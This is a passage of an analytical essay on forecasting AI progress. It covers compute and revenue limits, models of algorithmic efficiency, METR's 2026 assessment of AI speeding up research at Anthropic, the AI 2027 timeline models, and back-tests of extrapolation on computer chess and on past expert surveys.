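The best argument that fast growth can continue is that AI now earns money, which developers can spend on more compute. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold in 2026. Some of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Its revenue has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- or fourfold, so the total would grow faster even if neither company sped up. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it earns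 most of the revenue, but it can't for long. At eightfold a year, $100 billion of revenue would become $51 trillion in three years, nearly half of world output. Revenue can pay for a few more years of fast growth, but the size of the world economy limits it, just as it limits spending.

A sudden rise in spending can also push up prices before it adds much compute, because power stations, grid connections and chip factories take years to build. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that developers could probably carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. It expected power and chip production to be the tightest limits. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year from mid-2025, it will reach that level in early 2029, so these limits may begin to matter within about three years.

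Training data could run short too. Epoch AI put the stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this limit, at least in mathematics and coding, because a model can generate its own training data by attempting problems that a program can check.

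Reinforcement learning may also have temporarily raised the growth rate. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. Suppose a developer's total compute grows fivefold a year, and reinforcement learning starts with 1% of it. Raising that share to 5% and then 25% would increase reinforcement learning compute 25-fold a year, but at that pace the share would reach 100% before the end of the third year. After that, reinforcement learning compute could grow only as fast as the total. A trend fitted to the years when the share was rising would be too steep for the years that follow.

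### What a slowdown in compute would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate how much slower growth in compute would delay the time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by *A*, the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency improves as researchers run experiments:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *E*^λ / *A*^β

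Here *E* is the compute used for experiments, λ is how much additional experiments help, and β is how much harder improvements become as the algorithms get better. This equation has the same form as Davidson's for AI technology, with experimental compute in place of researchers.

If *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, because the growth rate of *A* stays constant only when *E*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast. Progress in algorithms therefore depends on growing compute too, and would not continue unaffected if compute growth slowed. Between 2019 and 2025, compute and the time horizon both grew exponentially. Whitfill and colleagues show that under these assumptions the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the horizon.

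One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under this forecast, the 50% time horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the doublings happen after the slowdown. For example, if the doubling time goes from seven months to fourteen, each remaining doubling takes seven months longer, so six of them delay the milestone by three and a half years.

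As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which uses one set of algorithms. The theoretical model being checked predicts a straight line when the horizon is plotted against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales. A single slope for all the comparisons explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each AI model used its compute. The horizons levelled off somewhat among the largest AI models, and most of the horizons were inferred from scores on other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

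These projected dates are already outdated. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. Even at 196 days per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours around the start of 2028. The projected slowdown begins at about that time, so it would hardly delay that milestone. But it could still delay by years the point when AI can do year-long tasks or meet a higher standard of reliability.

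A bigger problem is that progress may have sped up without a matching rise in the growth of compute. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's recent acceleration. The model is consistent with this only if compute for experiments grew faster, or if something the model leaves out has become important. It leaves out researchers' labour, whether human or AI, so it rules out AI speeding up its own development through better software alone. Whitfill and colleagues say the model applies only while compute is the main bottleneck. It is useful for estimating the effect of a compute shortage, but it can't be used to judge whether AI researchers could make up for one.

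### Whether progress gets harder

In 2011, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote in MIT Technology Review that a "complexity brake" slows research. The more deeply scientists understand a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. They argued that faster computers wouldn't be enough for human-level AI, because people would still have to write the software, which would require understanding how human thinking works.

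Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design can't be more complex than the genome that encodes it. He put the genome at about 50 million bytes after compression, about half of it relevant to the brain. He argued that much of the brain's apparent complexity comes from repeated patterns and from learning.

Kurzweil's limit on the brain's design is useful, but it is little help in estimating how long people would take to work that design out, because even a short program can be very hard to understand from its behaviour. Later events weakened Allen and Greaves's argument in a different way, as developers built language models without first working out how people think. A great deal of progress didn't require that understanding, though the remaining progress may.

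The rising amount of research needed for each improvement is better evidence that growth may slow. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), estimated that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had four decades earlier, in the early 1970s. Chips still improved exponentially over that period because the industry increased its research effort by about 7% a year. In the equation above, β represents this rising difficulty. Growth can stay exponential as ideas get harder to find, as long as the inputs also grow exponentially, but progress slows when the inputs stop growing.

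Exponential growth can also end because people don't need any more of what is growing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the iPod as an example in a 2017 essay on mistakes in predicting AI, one of which he calls exponentialism. An iPod costing about $400 held 10 gigabytes in 2002 and 160 in 2007. If capacity had kept doubling every year, it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPhone that year held 256. Engineers could have built in more storage, but people already had enough room for their music.

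Whether the iPod comparison applies to AI depends on demand. Someone with a full music library gains little from twice the storage, but an employer whose AI can do day-long projects would probably pay for one that can do week-long projects. So far, the revenue figures support this. But Brooks's example shows why physical limits alone are not enough to predict when growth will end, since the iPod trend stopped far below any of them.

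### How AI could speed up AI research

Many people expect progress to accelerate because AI systems are becoming useful for AI research. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), some economic models imply that automating this research could compress many years of progress into months.

The same equation shows when this would happen. Suppose research depends on labour instead of experimental compute, and AI does all of it. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. This multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of further improvements divides it by 2^β. So there are three cases:

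- If λ is greater than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates.
- If they are equal, growth stays exponential.
- If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer, and the feedback only delays the slowdown.

Each doubling takes about 10% less time than the last if λ exceeds β by 0.15, and about 10% more if λ falls short of β by 0.14. Whether growth runs away or gradually slows therefore depends on a small difference between two quantities that nobody has measured well. The calculation also assumes that AI researchers never have to wait for compute to run their experiments, but Whitfill and colleagues think such waits would hold them back.

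### Doublings that keep getting shorter

If each doubling takes just 10% less time than the one before, the quantity becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. For example, if the first doubling takes one year, the next takes 0.9 years, the one after that 0.81, and so on. The infinite series sums to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 years.

In *Timelines Forecast*, the timeline model behind the AI 2027 scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave a lot of weight to faster-than-exponential growth. They estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods extended METR's time horizon, starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months in March 2025. Lifland gave a 45% chance to each doubling taking 10% less time than the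 last, 45% to ordinary exponential growth, and 10% to doublings that took longer and longer. Jurkovic gave these 40%, 50% and 10%. These estimates left out any extra speed from AI doing research, which they added separately.

They expected shorter doubling times for two reasons. First, METR's data showed a faster trend from 2024 onwards, though it was based on few models. Second, they argued that, for a person, going from one-month projects to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one day to two. Someone who can plan and correct their own work over a month may need few new skills to do it for two. They acknowledged that this might not apply to AI systems, which have relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

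The table shows how much the assumption matters. It uses their starting horizon and central doubling time but leaves out their other adjustments. Jurkovic's central guess for the horizon a superhuman coder would need was 1.5 working months, while Lifland's was 10 years, with a range up to 1,200 years.

| Horizon needed | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
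| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 104 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | never | 45 months |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, moving the end point from ten years to 1,200 adds only four months. Lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 seconds has about the same effect. The date therefore depends mostly on the 10% and hardly on where AI is now or how far it has to go, the two things an extrapolation is supposed to use. If each doubling were 5% shorter instead, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and a handful of noisy measurements isn't enough to distinguish 5% from 10%. In June 2025, the pseudonymous critic titotal similarly objected that the model's curve reaches infinity on a fixed date.

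A system that could complete any project a person could, however long, would have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely intelligent. A curve that reaches infinity may therefore be reasonable near the end of the scale, but the date at which it does so needs better support. METR compared curves on models up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity.

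Lifland and Jurkovic have corrected the model several times. In May 2025, Lifland's central date from the time-horizon method moved from 2027 to 2029. In December they disclosed a bug in their calculation of how much AI speeds up research progress before the superhuman coder arrives. If AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the halfway figure should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The error had made the central date about nine months too early.

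The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 and released a new model that December. 一色 reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article in the Japanese trade press, that the new model's representative dates were May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for AI far beyond human intelligence. 一色 attributes the later dates to limits on power, data-centre construction and chips, which the old model had largely neglected. Marcus had already argued, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, that an earlier postponement proved the scenario never rested on sound analysis.

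The dates have since changed again. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the forecasters put AGI between 2029 and 2032 after grading their own predictions in February 2026. By November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* described recent updates from the project's leaders as forecasts of a singularity fairly soon, meaning a point at which AI improves so quickly that it leaves human abilities far behind. Forecasters should revise their dates when new data come in, but revisions of several years in both directions suggest that the error band around any one date should be at least that wide.

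### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures for training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it.

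METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Progress on the company's own version of the ECI sped up 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of doing the calculation gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

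METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it is very unsure of this figure. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the rate would be about 1.2. METR also thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI has helped mostly by assisting human researchers, and the research it did by itself has played only a small role so far.

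Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains in informal Slack polls. Users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

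The forum post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more* explains the second problem. If one stage of the work speeds up fourfold, the next-slowest stage becomes the bottleneck, and the whole project speeds up by less. Suppose AI makes half of a company's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The work then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, so the company is 1.8 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, the company would only be twice as fast. So a twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for Anthropic could both be correct.

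Code output has the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

The assessment would be more convincing if outsiders could check it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the decision on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also says that many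 of METR's conclusions match his own.

Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR doesn't claim that it would settle the matter. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together, and METR's own team disagreed. Before the assessment, METR had reasons to expect less acceleration. Returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so a marked speed-up would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input. METR now thinks AI may be that input.

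METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check, or to unusually slow growth at Anthropic before late 2025. It also says it may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen further recently, or if the index doesn't capture part of the models' effect on real work.

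Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

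### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

A company can double its rate of progress without entering a self-sustaining loop. In the equation, a one-off increase in research labour speeds up progress until the easier improvements run out, and growth then drifts back towards its old rate. The faster rate lasts only if effective labour grows faster than before. It keeps rising without other inputs only if the benefit of better AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the research. About a year of faster progress isn't enough to tell which of these is happening.

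Some people read the evidence as a sign that the loop has begun. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human help, less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and the research is close to fully automated by the end of that year. METR saw no clear evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident that it found them all.

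Public data give weaker evidence of acceleration. thezvi acknowledges that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The ECI frontier across all developers has risen fairly steadily since late 2024. Unreleased models may explain the difference, since they account for the newest points in METR's estimate. If Anthropic releases them, the public data will catch up, and the public frontier should then rise faster if the acceleration is real and spreading.

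OpenAI's record of agents on real research tasks is harder to reconcile with a strong loop. These agents would have to do the research if the loop were to run by itself, and Naam finds that their horizon at 80% success has been falling behind the benchmark trend. Their horizon at 50% success seems to have grown much faster, and an assistant that often fails can still save a researcher time, because the researcher can discard the failures. Failures would do much more harm in an unsupervised chain of AI researchers, because later work would build on mistakes that nobody had caught.

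There is decent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at one company, but very little evidence that the speedup could continue without people or growing supplies of compute. This is consistent with AI removing some bottlenecks and leaving others. In that case, progress could run at double speed for a while, then slow when the remaining work is mostly waiting for experiments, chips or human decisions.

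### What a changing pace does to the date

For a near target, the forecaster may not need to know whether growth will speed up or slow down. The table starts from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in March 2026 and METR's fastest doubling time, 89 days. It shows three cases: each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same time, or 10% more.

| Length of task | Doublings shorten | Steady pace | Doublings lengthen |
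|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 0.7 years | 0.8 years | 0.9 years |
| A working year | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| A forty-year career | 1.8 years | 3.0 years | 5.4 years |

The estimates for a month-long task differ by less than three months, which is smaller than the error in measuring the starting horizon. For a task that takes a working year, they differ by one year, and for one that takes a career, by more than three and a half years. The loop would also have little time to affect the nearest target, and limits on power and chips may not begin to matter until around 2029. A forecast for software tasks in 2027 can therefore rest mainly on the measured trend. A forecast for the 2030s depends much more on whether AI can replace the researchers and compute that have driven growth so far, which can't be inferred from the past curve.

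## Testing the method on earlier forecasts

A forecaster can find out how well extrapolation works by back-testing it. They pick an earlier year, discard all later data, and write down the end point as people stated it then. They then apply the method to the remaining data and compare the result with what happened. Forecasters can easily cheat without meaning to, because someone who knows the outcome will tend to choose a measure that turned out to matter.

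Computer chess allows a clearer test than most of AI, because programs' ratings go back to the 1950s and the end point was stated early. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. His prediction was thirty years too early, and extending a straight line through the ratings gave a much closer date.

### What a chess rating measures

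Chess players have Elo ratings, which go up when they score better than expected against their opponents and down when they score worse. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the usual formula for a player rated *x* points above an opponent:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*x*/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player rated 200 points higher should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%. A beginner is rated about 800, a master 2200 and a grandmaster 2500. Only eleven people had passed 2800 when Regan wrote.

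Epoch AI uses the same S-curve for the ECI. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so if a rating climbs in a straight line, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. At 40 points a year, those odds double every three years.

### Projecting the champion's defeat

| Year | Program | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Alex Bernstein's program | 800 |
| 1967 | MacHack | 1,500 |
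| 1981 | Cray Blitz | 2,200 |
| 1993 | Deep Thought II | 2,550 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | over 2,700 |

The first and last ratings come from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Robot* (1998) describes a rise from the lowest human level to the highest in forty years. The early ratings are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) found no source for Moravec's rating of 800, or for a rival chart by L. Stephen Coles that starts above 1,000 in about 1950.

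Coles made the projection himself in *Computer Chess*, an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. AI Impacts dates the article to 2002, but in it Coles expects IBM to finish building Deep Blue by the end of 1993, so he must have written it before then. He estimated that the best programs were gaining 40 points a year and the best humans two. With the gap closing by 38 points a year, he projected that programs would catch up in 1997, at a rating of about 2,820. On 11 May 1997, Deep Blue won the last game of its match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to finish 3½–2½ ahead.

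Coles's forecast hit the exact year partly by luck. Tracing his lines back from the crossing point gives 1993 ratings of 2,660 for the best program and 2,812 for the best human. But he rated Deep Thought II, the strongest program of the day, at only about 2,550. Starting from that figure widens the gap to 262 points and moves the projected date to 2000. Farmer and Lafond's random-walk method starts from the latest value, so it would have done slightly worse here than the fitted line.

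Coles moved his forecast to 1994, earlier than his trend line implied, because IBM was planning a machine with 1,000 processors that would examine a billion positions a second, and people speculated that it would have a rating of 3,400. The machine IBM built examined 200 million positions a second, lost its first match to Kasparov in 1996 and won the second a year later. Inside knowledge of the project made the forecast worse, probably because engineers' schedules slip, whereas the trend line already included the effect of past delays.

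Forecasting would have been harder in earlier years. The next table extends a straight line from the first rating through the rating of each year's best program to 2,800, roughly the champion's level in the 1990s.

| Year of forecast | Date if programs started at 800 in 1957 | Date if they started at 1,000 in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 1986 | 2011 |
| 1981 | 1991 | 1996 |
| 1993 | 1998 | 2000 |

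In 1967 the two starting points gave dates 25 years apart, and there was little reason to prefer one over the other, except that nobody had a complete chess program running in 1950. By 1981 the gap was five years. A forecaster using either starting point that year would have been within about six years of the correct date, sixteen years before the end point was reached. Few of the forecasts later in this section did as well.

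### What happened in 1997, exactly

Even in chess, the end point had to be defined carefully. After the match, David Levy, a Scottish International Master, asked whether Deep Blue was now stronger than Kasparov. Levy (1997) compared earlier predictions with extrapolations of positions examined per second and of rating gained per year. He placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players, along with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, but did not rank it clearly first.

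A six-game match is too short to settle whether Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov. If it was 120 points weaker, it would score two points out of six on average. It scored three and a half, which could easily be luck.

AI Impacts uses a stricter end point, the year the best program's rating passed the highest ever held by a human. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, that was 2006, when Rybka reached 2902 against Kasparov's record of 2851. The list covers programs on standard computers, so it would have missed a special-purpose machine like Deep Blue. Still, a forecaster who projected 1997 would have had the right year for Deep Blue's match but would have been nine years too early by the rating measure.

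### Why the line was straight

Chess programs choose moves by looking ahead. If each side has ten plausible moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. Multiplying computing power by a fixed factor therefore adds a fixed number of moves to the search. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, found by experiment that each extra move of depth was worth about 200 rating points. Prost (2012), in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, uses this to explain why progress in ratings from the mid-1960s to 2011 was "strikingly linear" even though computing power grew exponentially.

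Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Computing power grew 38% a year, and ratings rose 37.6 points a year. A tenfold increase in computing power went with 242 more points, so the yearly growth in computing power accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 points. Regan notes that a program using a standard shortcut must still examine about six times as many positions to search one move deeper. At 242 points per tenfold increase, a sixfold increase is worth 188 points, close to what Ken Thompson measured on Belle.

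Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in performance to computing power. That overstates what the data can show, because any two quantities that rise steadily for sixty years will be closely correlated. When they compared changes instead of levels, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of only 93 rating points and explained 3% of the variation. They also cite an experiment suggesting that a modern chess program on a 1994 home computer would have played at Kasparov's level. The hardware to beat him may therefore have been on sale three years before Deep Blue did so in 1997, but the software didn't exist yet. Coles had extrapolated ratings, so he didn't need to know how much of the improvement came from hardware and how much from software.

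He did worry that progress might follow an S-curve and level off near the human champion, because an extra move of depth could add 250 points below master level but only about 100 above it. Instead, programs passed the human level at about their usual pace. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds regular progress on the Swedish list from 1984 to 2018, with no jump equal to ten or more years of ordinary progress. By 2020 the best program was rated 3558, nearly 700 points above any human in history.

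### What chess did not predict

Chess suited extrapolation because it already had a rating scale, the target on that scale barely moved, and computing power grew steadily for decades. But these conditions gave no basis for predicting what would follow once a machine became champion. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a recollection that the first generation of AI researchers expected great chess playing to reveal the core of human intelligence. Someone who held that view in 1981 could have used the ratings to predict human-like machines in the 1990s. They would have been about right on the date for chess but badly wrong about human-like behaviour.

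Coles had predicted this. He asked what the victory would mean for other areas of AI and answered, "Sadly, not much", because brute-force search would not carry over to robotics or to expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. The victory did not even show when computers would win at Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years or longer to beat people at the game. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol nineteen years later, with roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue. Go programs gained 246 rating points for each tenfold increase in computing power, almost the same as chess programs, so a forecaster with a good series of Go ratings could have done far better than Hut. The forecaster would have needed that series because the chess trend does not give the rating at which Go programs start.

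### Dates from hardware trends

Moravec took Deep Blue's win over Kasparov as support for his scale for comparing computers with brains. On that scale, the machine had about 3% of human processing power, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his own brain to chess with an efficiency of 3%. This is weak support, since nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If Deep Blue had won with 1% or 10% of human processing power, Moravec could have proposed that efficiency instead.

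Moravec used the scale to forecast dates. A collection of forecasts described by Muehlhauser contains only three published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three were made by extrapolating computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Kurzweil later used the same method. The table compares forecasts from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* with what happened.

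| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Moravec: brain-level computing (10¹³ calculations a second) for $10 million before 2010 | Correct, by 2003 |
| Moravec: the same for $1,000 by 2030 | Correct, by about 2017 |
| Kurzweil: brain-level computing (10¹⁶ a second) for $1,000 around 2020 | More than 200 times too high |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes the Turing test by 2029 | Five-minute version passed by 2025 |
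| Moravec: robots with human intelligence common within fifty years, or by 2038 | Not so far |

The hardware verdicts are based on arithmetic of ordinary precision on machines of the time. In 2003, Virginia Tech built a supercomputer that performed about 10¹³ operations a second for about $5 million. In 2020, a $699 graphics card performed about 3 × 10¹³, or roughly 4 × 10¹³ per $1,000. Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ for $1,000 was over 200 times that. If performance per dollar keeps improving 1.5-fold a year, hardware will reach his figure in about 2034. Chips that use less precise arithmetic, which is good enough for most AI, narrow the gap somewhat.

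The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec forecast, but nothing human-like ran on the Virginia machine. Kurzweil missed his hardware date by more than a decade, yet his date for human-like behaviour looks good, at least for short conversations. (He had a much longer and harder test in mind, which models may or may not pass by 2029.) The method assumes that brain-level hardware causes human-like behaviour, so an error in the hardware date should come with a similar error in the behaviour date. Neither forecast fits that pattern. Kurzweil deserves credit for his behaviour date, but it is poor evidence for his method.

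One problem with these forecasts is that their target is uncertain. Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's speed range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a thousandfold difference that would take seventeen years to cover at 1.5-fold growth a year. The other problem is that these figures cover only the speed needed to run a mind that already exists. Language models owe much of their ability to the computation developers used to train them, which neither man's headline figure included.

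### What forecasters actually said

Most people who predict when AI will arrive haven't used a trend line. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Most commonly, people predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after they made the prediction. Expert predictions looked no different from those of amateurs, or from older predictions whose dates had already passed.

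Between 1959 and 1970, the mathematician I. J. Good's predicted date for machine intelligence moved about fifteen years later, though the milestones he predicted differed a little. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about twenty years, which points to 1979. In 1962 he expected an explosion of machine intelligence in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

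Muehlhauser checked the original sources and found that some of the famous failures are less clear than their reputation suggests. In 1960, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs on rough ground, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article made enough other mistakes, including getting Alan Turing's first name wrong, that his denial is believable.

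Better evidence about that period comes from a 1972 survey in which 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. Of these, 27% said within twenty years, 32% said twenty to fifty, and 42% said more than fifty, which meant after 2022. So the largest group was pessimistic at a time that people now remember for its hype. Some founders, including Good and Simon, were far too optimistic, but they were not typical.

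Pessimists made mistakes too. In 1968 Levy bet John McCarthy that no program would beat him at chess within ten years. He was right, but he treated that as evidence about the next thirty years. In 1973, when he was well ahead, he speculated that no program would even become an International Master before 2000. He wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, according to Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, which reproduces part of a magazine interview with him. Levy won the bet in 1978 by 4½–1½, but the program took a game off him, and by 1979 he had changed his mind. Deep Thought beat him in 1989.

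### How the 2016 milestones turned out

Surveys that ask about specific tasks are easier to grade. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, written in about 2023, Alexander compared the outcomes for 32 milestones from AI Impacts' 2016 survey with the years in which the median respondent gave each a 50% chance. By his count, the forecasts were too early for six milestones and too late for six. His table shows eight that came late or were already overdue, but three of those were late by a year or less. AI wrote simple Python programs in 2021, five years earlier than forecast. When he checked, it had still not folded laundry as well as the best people, which the experts had expected by 2021, or beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds.

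Those forecasts look well calibrated, but the ones AI Impacts collected in summer 2022, when it asked mostly different researchers the same questions, were very badly calibrated. Of the milestones Alexander counted as achieved, nine had come sooner than the new forecasts and none later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Three had already happened when the survey went out, including a poker program's victory over professionals in 2019, which the median respondent expected in 2027. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five more that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

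Alexander's explanation is that people choose a distance that sounds reasonable for a task of that difficulty, whatever year it is. A medium-hard task sounds five to ten years off, which happened to be about right in 2016 but not in 2022. If respondents had been estimating real dates, those dates should have changed between surveys only in response to new information. If they had only been choosing distances, the dates should have moved six years later. The median shift was three years. The 2022 respondents also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

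This affects how much weight the 2016 forecasts deserve. The Brier score Rethink Priorities calculated for them was only a little better than the score for always saying 50%, which already suggested modest skill. The second survey suggests that some of this apparent skill was luck. The longest-range forecasts also had very large errors. In 2016, the median forecast was that AI would prove publishable mathematical theorems in 2066 and get a top score in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, in 2051. Six years later, the medians were 2037 and 2027. AI has improved so much at mathematics since then that even the revised dates look too late.

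The Forecasting Research Institute similarly reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress.

Professional forecasters do somewhat better, though AI seems hard for them too. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 resolved questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession by 1.25 points overall but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. The AI questions may have been harder. Either way, forecasters with some knowledge of the subject did better than a rule that uses none.

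### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario made the opposite error from the surveys. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. It later put the figure closer to 75%. At 65%, two years of predicted progress take 3.1 years, and at 75% they take 2.7. That is a fairly small error so far for one of the most aggressive forecasts published.

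It could become a large one. The scenario's progress speeds up as AI takes over research, so most of the change comes late, and 2025 tested only the slow beginning. The grade also depends on what is counted. Naam found a gap of more than a hundredfold when he compared the original forecast with agents' success on real work at OpenAI. Still, the 2025 results are useful because they fell between two forecasts. The scenario predicted too much progress and the institute's median expert too little, although the same benchmarks were available for both.

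### Errors in each direction

Forecasts that predicted too early a date tend to treat one component as the whole. Early researchers did this with chess, and Moravec with processing speed. Coles did it on a smaller scale when he assumed that a planned machine would arrive on schedule and play as well as its speed implied. In each case, something the forecast left out had to happen first.

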